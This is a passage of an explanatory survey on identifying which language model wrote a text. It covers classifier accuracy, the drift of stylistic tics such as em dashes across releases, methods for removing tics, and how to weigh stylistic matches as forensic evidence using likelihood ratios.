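The amount of training data mattered a great deal. The team split the models into one group with 10 to 35 training books each and another with only three to five. They used macro-F1, which combines how many of a model's books a method finds with how often it is right when it names that model, averaged over the models. Out of a perfect score of 1, the best result was 0.96 for the models with many training books and 0.67 for those with few. A long book contains a lot of evidence about its source, but it is still only one example of how a model writes a book.

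Shetty and colleagues also developed a fingerprint that needs fewer examples. GPT-2, a small, old language model, processes the book and calculates at each token how uncertain it is about what comes next. The method maps the most common changes in this uncertainty from one token to the next, then finds the training book with the most similar map. This gave the 0.67 for models with few training books. The method needs about 10,000 tokens to work well, so it would be of little use for a student essay or an online review. Shetty and colleagues leave shorter texts as an open problem.

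### Close relatives

Models from the same company don't always write alike. Modarres and colleagues also had classifiers choose between two models from the same family, so chance was 50%. Accuracy was 61.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small.

Classifiers could also tell distilled models from their larger teachers, distinguishing Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter version from its 27-billion-parameter teacher 77.9% of the time and a distilled version of Mistral NeMo from the original 99.6% of the time.

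To find out how small a difference a classifier can detect, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a little further on mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition can be applied at any strength, so they made versions of each model with between 5% and 100% of the change. On average, a classifier that used only vocabulary could tell these versions from the original about 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. It could tell one strength from the next only 52% of the time for Llama and 57% for Qwen. A single text is therefore weak evidence of whether a model or a slightly modified copy wrote it.

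### When the true source is not on the list

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from closed-set tests, in which the classifier must pick from a list of candidates that always includes the true source. Someone with an anonymous text usually can't be sure that their list is complete, because there are hundreds of models and companies keep releasing more.

A closed-set classifier must attribute every text to one of the models it was trained on, even when a different model wrote it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Its high accuracy on the models in its training data did not reveal this problem. Modarres and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work.

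An open-set test includes texts from sources that were not in the classifier's training data, and the classifier is scored as correct when it rejects them. Classifiers usually reject a text when their confidence in their best guess falls below a set threshold. A higher threshold leads to more rejections of texts from unknown sources, but also of texts from models in the training data.

Shetty and colleagues left out each of their ten models in turn and tested whether methods trained on the other nine would reject its books. The best score was 0.58 for the models with many books and 0.51 for those with few. A method that counted words and other short patterns had scored 0.96 on known models with many training books, but only 0.28 when the source was unknown.

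The threshold seems to be much of the problem. In a separate test on equal numbers of books from known and unknown models, the team measured how well each method's confidence separated the two groups, without choosing a threshold. The best methods had an AUROC of 0.92 and the pattern-counting method had 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Confidence was therefore usually higher for known models, but a threshold chosen using their books was often too high or too low for an unfamiliar model.

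When a method failed to reject an unknown model, it often chose a close relative, such as GPT-5.1 for a book by GPT-4.1. This was especially common for models with few training books. A method based on BERT scored 0.04 for rejecting them, but 0.55 if naming a member of the right family counted as correct. Such a mistake can still help someone who only wants to know which company's model wrote a text.

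Ko and colleagues tried a different rejection rule. They trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini, and had it reject a text if none of its three adapted copies of a language model gave the text a higher probability than the original did. It rejected 68% of the texts by Falcon3 and 75% of those by Granite 3.0, two models outside the three families. But it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts by any of seven recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, which are also outside those families. The rule can therefore fail almost completely on some unfamiliar models, particularly if they write like a model from one of the three families. Ko and colleagues leave attribution to unseen families for future work.

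Another method is to query the suspected model directly. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier system, LLMmap, which sends a model eight chosen prompts and identifies which of 42 versions it is with more than 95% accuracy. This helps to check which model an online service uses, but not to find the source of a text someone else has posted.

General-purpose chatbots can now attribute text without special training. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose among four models as the source of 900 political analyses, without showing it any examples. It recognized 97% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's texts, 79% of its own and 62% of GPT-5.2's, but only 44% of Mistral Large's. A classifier trained for the task made almost no mistakes, with F1 scores of 0.97 to 1.00 across the four models.

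In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They asked five recent models to name the developer and version behind each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Because the answer could be any model, there is no fixed chance level.

| Model naming the source | Right company, for texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | Right company, for texts by the other eight companies' models | Right version, all texts |
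|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The explanations from the three best models had many clues in common, including punctuation: curly quotation marks for GPT, a mixture of curly and straight ones for Gemini, and spaces around dashes for Claude. These explanations may not describe what determined the answers, but they are specific enough to check against the text.

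The 99.8% overstates Fable 5.2's ability, because the model often attributed unfamiliar models' texts to a company it knew well. The percentages imply that 13 of the 34 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If all the mistakes about other companies' texts named one of these three, an answer naming one of them would be right only about half the time in this test. It would be right more often if some of those mistakes named a smaller company. Even when the best models got the company right, they usually named an older version than the one that wrote the text.

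## How the tics change from one model version to the next

The models in Desai and colleagues' test probably named outdated versions so often because their training data predated most text by the newest models. A classifier has the same problem, since it learns the habits of existing models and the next release may write differently.

### New tics replace old ones

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) describes a study by Graphite, a digital marketing agency that has made its data public. Graphite collected 10,000 web articles that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models then each wrote 10,000 articles on the same topics, using the same prompt, which didn't ask them to imitate people or avoid well-known tics. Graphite left out rare expressions and counted a word, short phrase or pattern with gaps as a tic if a model used it at least twice as often as people did.

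Of the nearly 13,000 tics identified, 65% belonged to only one of the three model families. GPT-6 Astra favored corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 favored superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored formal transitions such as "furthermore".

Tics also differed between releases from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as its successor, Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Of all the tics found in either model, only 45% were found in both. That figure overstates the change. Astra had around 3,700 tics and Sol slightly fewer, so about 60% of Astra's tics were already tics of Sol. The cutoff for counting an expression as a tic also exaggerates the change, because an expression that goes from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as a new tic even though the model's use of it has barely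 changed.

Graphite tracked 11 well-known tics, including stock endings and words such as "delve" and "landscape", and found that their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. Astra used well-known tics of this kind 29% less often than people did, so anyone who judges by such a list would suspect human writers more often than Astra. Other habits were strong or growing, such as describing things by what they are not, which Astra did 12 times as often as people.

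Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, six days after the study came out. An October 1 update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) gives the rates as 2.92 per 1,000 words for Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one em dash in 67,000 words.

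The total number of tics fell by only 4% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 largely dropped "is genuinely", which Opus 5 had used 26 times as often. But it used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tics | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 | – |
| Difference from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 | – |
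| Mannered-prose score | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 | 6.65 |

The second row compares how often models and people use each word, and a lower number means more similar use. "Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Claude Opus 5 scored it from 0 to 100 on a sample of 1,000 topics, so that row reflects one model's judgment, partly of its own writing. Which model writes most like people depends on the measure, since Opus 5.5 has the more human vocabulary but Astra has the plainer style.

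Graphite concludes that tics change but do not go away. That is true so far, although Claude's have become fewer. Opus 4 had 3,746, and Opus 5.5 had about a third fewer. GPT models show no such trend. Astra had slightly more tics than Sol, and its vocabulary differed more from people's than Sol's or GPT-4.1's did.

### Does Claude use more em dashes than people?

*The Economist* and Graphite disagree about Claude's em dashes. The magazine's July 2026 study, which Gruber quotes, covered 1.2 million words of human and chatbot writing and found that Claude was the only one of four chatbots to use more em dashes than people. Druck's Graphite study found that Claude Opus 5 used about as many as people. Both studies found that ChatGPT used far fewer, and in Graphite's data Astra's rate was 88% below the human rate.

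*The Economist* and Graphite may have tested different versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes about three times as often in Freeburg's essays as Opus 5 did in Graphite's articles. If *The Economist* tested a version older than Opus 5, both results could be right.

*The Economist* and Graphite also compared Claude with different human writing. *The Economist* used its own articles and checked the results against journalism from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and excerpts from popular novels, while Graphite used web articles. Human writers vary so much in their use of em dashes, as Freeburg also found, that the same Claude article could have an above-average number by one standard and an ordinary number by the other.

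The models' tasks differed as well. *The Economist* gave each chatbot an AI-generated summary of one of its articles and asked for a new version, while Graphite asked for articles on a wide range of topics. Habits can depend on the kind of text. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted constructions such as "not X, but Y" in texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In answers to informal questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Boggia treats these differences as only suggestive, because they would not be statistically significant after a correction for testing seven genres. Still, researchers who looked only at speeches would conclude that Claude overuses the construction, and those who looked only at answers to informal questions would conclude that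 Claude avoids it.

The drop in em dashes between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is more reliable than either comparison with people, because Graphite gave both models the same topics and the same prompt. Because of this drop, anyone studying Claude's newest Opus model would now find far fewer em dashes than in most human writing.

*The Economist* suggests looking for missing punctuation instead. The chatbots it tested used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses, partly because they wrote longer sentences. Their most overused word was "and". These habits may last longer than the em dash did, since few readers notice them and developers have less reason to remove them.

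### Emoji in ChatGPT's messages

The *Washington Post* analyzed 328,744 ChatGPT messages. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, 70% of them contained an emoji and about a third contained a check mark. The analysis also found that "core" and "modern" were ChatGPT's new favorite words and that em dashes were still becoming more common. The messages must therefore predate the drop in em dashes that Graphite and *The Economist* measured, so the emoji figure may also be out of date.

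The figure also has no human comparison group. A chatbot that uses emoji in most of its conversations may leave them out when someone asks for an article. A long message is more likely to contain at least one emoji than a short one, so the percentage could rise just because a chatbot writes longer messages.

### Why tics fade

Complaints about a tic give AI companies a reason to reduce it, as they did with OpenAI's goblins. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because one of its posts about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained an em dash. A company that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements would prefer one that doesn't attract such accusations.

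Druck told Franzen that AI developers probably test for well-known tics and try to remove them. This is a guess that counting words in finished articles can't confirm, but it fits the pattern in Opus 5.5. The most notorious tic fell by 99% while the total number of tics fell by 4%, which would be a strange coincidence if the model's style had simply drifted. Mannered prose, a habit that Anthropic had already named, also fell by 37%.

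Developers can weaken a tic by changing the rewards in training, and even a mild dislike of it among raters could be enough to make it almost disappear. Opus 5 used em dashes about 195 times as often as Opus 5.5. Under the formula for preference tuning, with β at 0.05, raters would only need to choose the answer without a feature about 57% of the time to divide its odds by 195. This calculation is an illustration, since the two models may have started from different habits and Anthropic has not published these details.

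A simpler method is to tell the model to avoid the habit, as OpenAI did with goblins in Codex. Boggia tested this in Italian, and a one-line instruction reduced "not X, but Y" and similar constructions by half to nearly three-quarters. Fine-tuning a small addition to the model removed them almost entirely, and Boggia could restore the human rate by applying the addition at less than full strength. Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre, because the construction has legitimate uses. Removing a habit completely also creates a new oddity, such as the near absence of em dashes in Opus 5.5.

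### How to remove thousands of tics

The *Antislop* study also shows how a developer can remove tics in bulk. Paech and colleagues first use a program to list a model's most overused expressions. The list for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 includes "heart hammered ribs", a sequence 1,192 times as common in the model's stories as in human writing. The program skips small words such as "against".

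Simply banning the listed expressions works badly because models write in tokens. "Catatonic" may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", so a ban that blocks its first token also blocks every other word that begins with "cat". Banning 8,000 expressions this way lowered the model's score for writing quality from about 68 out of 100 to 28.

Paech and colleagues' program instead waits until the model has written a whole listed expression. It then goes back to the first token of the expression, lowers that token's probability, and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

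new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete ban). The team gives an example in which a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives the word a probability of 99%, and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.05%. With s at 0.2, the program divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, which leaves 0.99%. It considers only candidates at least a tenth as probable as the leading one, and "mural" falls short, so the model still writes "tapestry". In an ordinary story, where other words would fit almost as well, the same reduction would usually make the model pick one of them.

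This backtracking reduced the model's writing speed by 69% with 1,000 listed expressions and by 96% with 8,000. The team therefore used the program to collect data for training the model itself. Suppose the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and is about to continue with "Elara". The training example marks the token that begins "Elara" as rejected and the tokens that begin names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" as chosen. Training makes the chosen tokens more probable until they lead the rejected one by a set margin, and penalizes changes to the model's scores for other tokens.

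The team calls this method final token preference optimization (FTPO). It is a form of preference tuning, so the kind of training that can create a tic can also remove one. The table compares FTPO with DPO on the same preference pairs for Gemma 3 12B. Vocabulary diversity is relative to the original model.

| Training | Listed expressions | Reduction in their use | Writing quality (out of 100) | Vocabulary diversity |
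|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed about 90% of the listed expressions with almost no loss of quality by this measure. On a separate test of long stories, the score fell from 51.3 to 47.5 with the shortest list but rose to 52.3 with the longest. With DPO and the longest list, it fell to 26.9. Language models judged the writing in both tests, and Paech and colleagues suggest repeating them with human raters. FTPO also worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to become repetitive. The team had to restrict training to the model's last layer, and the listed expressions fell by only 66%.

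The study did not test whether a classifier could still recognize the treated models. It probably could, because the treatment reduced only the listed expressions. Sun and colleagues' classifiers could identify chatbots from much plainer vocabulary, and Opus 5.5 kept thousands of tics after losing its em dashes.

### Attribution to later versions

Ko and colleagues measured how changes between releases affect attribution. They trained classifiers on one version from each of five families, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested them on three later versions from each family. The newest included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prompts asked for continuous prose without lists or markdown, so the classifiers had to rely on wording and punctuation.

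The accuracy of ATLAS, the team's own method, fell from 99.7% on the training versions to 84.3% on later ones, while that of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%. When the later versions also wrote kinds of text that were missing from the training data, ATLAS scored 74.3% and Sun and colleagues' method scored 65.3%. Random guessing would score 20% in each case. ATLAS and a second method that the team examined release by release both made more errors with each step away from the training version.

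The errors also skewed toward Claude. ATLAS recognized more than 92% of the later Claude texts, but it also attributed 32.5% of the later Gemini texts and 13.7% of the later GPT texts to Claude. A high score on Claude's own texts is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the answer "Claude". Each family contributed the same number of texts, so even if ATLAS had recognized every Claude text, at most 68% of the texts it labeled "Claude" would have come from Claude. On unfamiliar kinds of text, where it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, the limit is 57%.

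Gemini may have become more like Claude, or it may only have lost the habits of Gemini 2.5 Flash, leaving Claude as the closest match among the other families. The errors look the same either way, because ATLAS could only assign text to one of the five families. Training a new classifier on the later versions would help to settle this. If it still confused Gemini with Claude, the two would have become more alike.

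Collecting more text from the old versions helps only a little. When Ko and colleagues increased the training data from 1,000 texts per family to about 30,000, ATLAS's accuracy on later versions rose from 80.1% to 84.4%. Limiting the influence of single tokens raised it by about as much, from 78.2% to 82.8%, in a test with 10,000 texts per family. The gain from limiting single tokens would make sense if some errors came from a few striking habits that a later version had dropped.

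### Detection across releases

New releases have less effect on methods that distinguish models from people. Ko and colleagues trained five such methods on the same old versions, and all five had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the later ones. New versions seem to change many of the habits that distinguish one family from another, but keep enough of the habits all chatbots share to be distinguishable from people.

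Zhang and colleagues tested detection across a longer period, using 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026. They trained a separate version of SurfacePrint, their typography-based detector, for each model and tested it on the other 16. As in their comparison of base and post-trained models, they removed all spaces and line breaks from the text.

Detectors trained on older models worked better on newer ones than the reverse. The detector trained on GPT-4o mini, from 2024, had an AUROC of 0.848 to 0.972 on later flagship models, but only 0.593 to 0.682 on models from before 2024. The detector trained on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.969 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.301, worse than guessing, on OPT-IML, a small model from 2022.

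Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies' post-training has converged on a shared formatting style. Another possibility is that newer models have stronger formatting habits. If so, a detector that learned a few weak habits from an old model would find them in a new one, but a detector trained on a new model would rely on formatting that the old model never produced. Results from the team's main detector, trained on all 17 models, fit this second explanation. Without spaces and line breaks, it scored 0.727 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.973 on GPT-5.4 mini, although it was trained on the same number of texts from each.

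Other kinds of detector have done worse on newer models. DNA-DetectLLM, which uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, scored 0.984 on OPT-IML but 0.847 on Gemma 4. Detecting models by their formatting could also stop working if developers make them use less of it. Zhang and colleagues expect their detector to need regular retraining, and note that anyone can defeat it now by cleaning up a text's punctuation and formatting.

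### How often a fingerprint needs renewing

How long a fingerprint lasts varies, because some releases change a model's style much more than others. ATLAS still identified Claude well across three later versions, but it attributed almost a third of the Gemini texts to Claude. Anyone who uses a classifier for attribution should test it on every major release and retrain it when it fails. A company can nearly eliminate a tic in one release, so updating the classifier once a year would be too slow.

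Retraining a detector doesn't take much text. With 1,000 examples per model family, ATLAS correctly attributed 98.7% of new texts from the versions it was trained on, and SurfacePrint's main detector used only 470 examples from each model. The old examples should stay in the training data, because people may keep using the older models and the texts those models have already written will remain online.

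People's lists of suspicious words go out of date just as quickly. On September 10, 2026, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham, in *How do we know if writing is AI?*, gave "genuinely" and "load-bearing" as examples of words that make prose seem to come straight from a language model. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which rarely writes "is genuinely". The word could still help a reader spot text from Opus 5, but its absence would no longer rule out Claude as the source.

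### Can a tic date a text?

If tics come and go with particular versions, they might help date a text. They work best for ruling out early dates. If a document supposedly from 2021 contained many of Opus 5's typical expressions at the rates typical of that model, the date would be suspect. One or two such expressions would mean little, because people used all of them before any chatbot did.

A tic is much less useful for showing that a text was written by a certain date. A text full of "is genuinely" may read more like Opus 5 than Opus 5.5, but its author could have used Opus 5 after Opus 5.5 came out. The prompt can also bring back or suppress a habit, as Freeburg found with Claude's em dashes, so an essay without em dashes could come from before or after the change in Opus 5.5.

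People also pick up chatbots' words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts, leaving out episodes that seemed scripted. Words that ChatGPT favors, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", suddenly became more common after its release, compared with an estimate of how people would have spoken without it. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot made participants use more of its words, even after another task had distracted them.

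A person who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT in 2023 may keep using it long after the newest chatbots have stopped, so the word is weak evidence of when a single text was written.

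## What a stylistic match can prove

A phrase typical of chatbots in someone's essay can quickly lead to an accusation. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four claims: the text resembles a model's writing, a model produced it, a particular person used the model, and that person broke a rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Style mainly helps to show whether a model produced the text, and forensic scientists have a standard way to calculate how strong a match is as evidence.

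### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds

The method compares two explanations, for example that model M wrote a text or that a person did. It uses odds, the chance of one explanation divided by the chance of the other. The prior odds are the odds before anyone considers the style. They depend on the other evidence, such as whether the supposed author has kept drafts. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the match if M wrote the text, divided by the probability of finding it if a person did. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the style into account:

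posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes M less likely.

An expert witness should report only the likelihood ratio, as *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) explains. The prior odds depend on what the judge or jury makes of the other evidence, which the expert can't know, and stating the posterior odds would come close to giving a verdict. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes a European verbal scale on which a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong".

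### How much one phrase is worth

Suppose a phrase appears in 10.5% of M's texts and 0.1% of people's, a likelihood ratio of 105. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that M wrote the text before the match is considered, the prior odds are 1 to 19. The match multiplies those odds by 105, which makes them 105 to 19, or a chance of about 85%.

A ratio of 105 makes M 105 times as likely as a person to have written the text only if the two were equally likely beforehand. Cuellar calls drawing that conclusion from the ratio alone the prosecutor's fallacy, and illustrates it with a murder case in which a zipper pull from the suspect's backyard matched the victim's jacket. Cuellar gets a ratio of 101 from a guess about how many other zipper pulls there were in the state. But if the pull could have been any of 505 million, the match alone gives posterior odds of only about 1 to 5 million that it came from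 the jacket. Other evidence could raise those odds.

The ratio also depends on who else might have written the text.

| Rival to M | Rival's texts with the phrase | Likelihood ratio | Chance that M wrote the text, if it was 1 in 20 before | Chance if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in general | 0.1% | 105 | 85% | 99% |
| A person who likes the phrase | 5% | 2.1 | 10% | 68% |
| A second model that learned the phrase from M | 5.25% | 2 | 10% | 67% |

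Miranda (2026) argues in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint* that em dashes are suspicious only if the writer didn't already use them. Checking the writer's earlier work replaces the general human rate with that writer's own, which can reduce a ratio of 105 to about 2.

The second model uses the phrase half as often as M does. The phrase is therefore good evidence that one of the two models wrote the text, but poor evidence of which one. Overlooking a model like this makes a match seem like stronger evidence than it is. If the 20,000 texts include 1,000 by M, 1,000 by the second model and 18,000 by people, the phrase would appear in about 105 of M's texts, 53 of the second model's and 18 of the people's. M would have written only 60% of the texts that contain the phrase, but anyone who didn't know about the second model would calculate 85%.

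The absence of the phrase is much weaker evidence. The phrase is missing from 89.5% of M's texts and 99.9% of people's, a ratio of 0.9, so its absence lowers the chance that M wrote the text from 5% to 4.5%.

An overuse ratio can't simply replace the likelihood ratio, because it usually counts every use of a word, while the likelihood ratio in this example depends on how many texts contain the phrase at least once. A single text that keeps repeating a name, like the Llama text about "Deborah", can produce a high overuse ratio even if no other text contains the name.

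### Counting the same habit twice

Multiplying the ratios of two phrases is correct only if the phrases are independent, meaning that neither M's texts nor people's are more likely to contain one phrase when they contain the other. But tics often occur together because they belong to the same formal or flowery style. Suppose a text contains a second phrase that also has a ratio of 105, and half of the texts with the first phrase also contain the second, whether M or a person wrote them. The second phrase then adds no evidence, and the combined ratio is still 105. With a prior chance of 1 in 20, the probability that M wrote the text is still 85%, but multiplying the ratios to get 11,025 would give 99.8%.

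Cuellar describes the same error in the case of Sally Clark, a British woman accused of murdering her two babies. An expert put the chance of one sudden infant death at 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But siblings share genes and a home, so the two deaths may not have been independent.

Repetition causes a similar problem within a single text. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, studied LambdaG, a method for testing whether a particular person wrote a text. LambdaG first replaces topic words with their part of speech. It then divides each token's probability based on the person's known writing by its probability based on other people's, and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A total of 4 should mean a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Many totals were between 50 and 100, which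 would mean ratios of at least 10^50. Barlow and colleagues suggest that the totals are this high because LambdaG counts every repetition of a habit as new evidence.

An impostor could exploit this. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. Each extra semicolon could have raised LambdaG's score, but linguists who examined the emails noticed that he used semicolons in different parts of a sentence than Debbie did.

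The usual remedy is calibration, in which researchers run the method on pairs of texts by known authors, then rescale its scores to fit how often each score occurs for same-author and different-author pairs. Barlow and colleagues also tried multiplying the score by the share of tokens that occur only once in the text, which reduces the score most for repetitive texts. This simple correction did better than standard calibration in about 45% of their tests. The raw scores of Ko and colleagues' ATLAS would probably need calibration too before anyone could treat them as likelihood ratios.

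### From a detector's accuracy to an accusation

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of human and AI-written texts. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. When half of the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. But if only 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of them and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 19 (95 ÷ 5) in both cases, and only the prior odds differ.

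If all 10,000 writers were honest, the detector would flag about 500 of them, and every flag would be wrong. The false-positive rate therefore matters most when few people cheat. In Schnell's example, reducing that rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false flags, and about 91% of all flags would be correct.

A result such as "98% AI-generated" has the same problem. Schnell points out that the number may be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look AI-written. Even if it is meant as a probability, it depends on how common AI-written texts were in the data used to calibrate the detector.

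False-positive rates vary widely in practice. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled the essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and less confident results raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by nonnative English speakers and found false-positive rates from 0.2% to 100%. If a detector flags every human text, its flag is no evidence that a text is AI-written, because the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1.

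A low average rate of false flags can also hide a high rate for some writers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a university where 10% of students naturally write so much like a chatbot that no detector can flag their work at a rate more than five percentage points below its rate for AI-written text. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written texts must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest work. If 10,000 students each hand in one honest text, at least 750 will be falsely flagged. The 10% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a better detector may not help if it uses only the text.

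### Ratios from the wrong genre

The ratio of 105 would also be wrong if the human rate came from a different kind of writing than the disputed text. Suppose the 0.1% comes from news articles, but the disputed text is an advertisement, and people use the phrase in 2% of advertisements. If M's rate is the same in both genres, the ratio falls to about 5, and the chance that M wrote the text is 22% instead of 85%. A tic can even be evidence for a model in one genre and against it in another, as Boggia found with Claude's "not X, but Y".

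*Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* used Amazon reviews to measure the effect of choosing the wrong data. The task was to decide whether the same person had written a review of a beauty product and a review of a film or TV show. The researchers calculated likelihood ratios using other reviews on those topics, then again using reviews of household goods and electronics. They scored the results with a measure that penalizes ratios that support the wrong answer, especially large ones. Lower scores are better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1.

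The average score was 0.78 with the right topics and 1.29 with the wrong ones, so the ratios from the wrong topics were worse than no ratios at all. With the wrong topics, the method still separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs about as well, but it exaggerated the strength of the evidence. A measure of ranking such as AUROC would miss this problem. Using reviews on all topics mixed together also made the results worse.

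### Likelihood ratios for model-written text

Forensic linguists increasingly have to consider whether a particular model produced a text, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). Most work on likelihood ratios, however, concerns which person wrote a text. Zeng and Nini applied likelihood-ratio methods to GPT-4o's imitations of real people. They gave the model samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They then ran six verification methods on the results and calibrated the scores.

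The methods generally classified the imitations correctly as not written by the person GPT-4o was copying. Some rejected them more reliably than texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary. This is encouraging for anyone trying to expose an impostor, although the study tested only one model, with fairly simple prompts.

A likelihood ratio that tests whether a particular person or someone else wrote a text can't establish that a model wrote it, because a low ratio could point to a chatbot or another person. To show that a particular model wrote the text, an investigator would need ratios that compare that model with other models and with plausible human authors, calibrated on the same kind of text. The classifier studies by Sun, Ko and their colleagues mainly report accuracy, which doesn't provide such a ratio for an individual text.

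### What many texts can settle

Ratios from independent texts multiply, so weak evidence can quickly become strong. Suppose ten independent texts come from one source, all contain the phrase, and the only candidates are M and the second model. Each text has a ratio of 2, so together they have a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. If the two models were equally likely at the start, the probability that M is the source rises from 50% to 99.9%.

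This calculation is valid only if nobody chose the texts because they contained the phrase. If the ten came from a collection of 100, the other 90, which lack the phrase, count too. M's texts are slightly less likely than the second model's to lack it, so each of the 90 has a ratio of about 0.945, and together they reduce the combined ratio from 1,024 to about 6. A larger collection could still settle the question. If 105 out of 1,000 texts contained the phrase, the combined ratio would be nearly 3 billion.

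*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that enough independent texts can reveal any difference between human and model writing, however small. But halving the difference can require about four times as many texts, and more if the texts depend on one another.

Checking more texts also raises the risk of a false accusation. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and one flag is enough to accuse someone, a person who wrote 100 texts has a 63% chance of being accused. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, limit this risk with a test based on imaginary bets. The stake starts at 1, and each bet is that a new text will get a different detector score from a known human text. If the source is human, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the stake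 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many texts are checked. The test declares the source a model only if the stake reaches 20.

On news articles by Google models available in 2024, the best versions needed about 100 texts when the researchers knew the right settings beforehand. Many versions that had to estimate the settings from the first ten texts needed about 300. The limit on false accusations also depends on a fair comparison. If the known human texts are from a different genre than the texts being tested, the two sets may score differently even when a person wrote everything.

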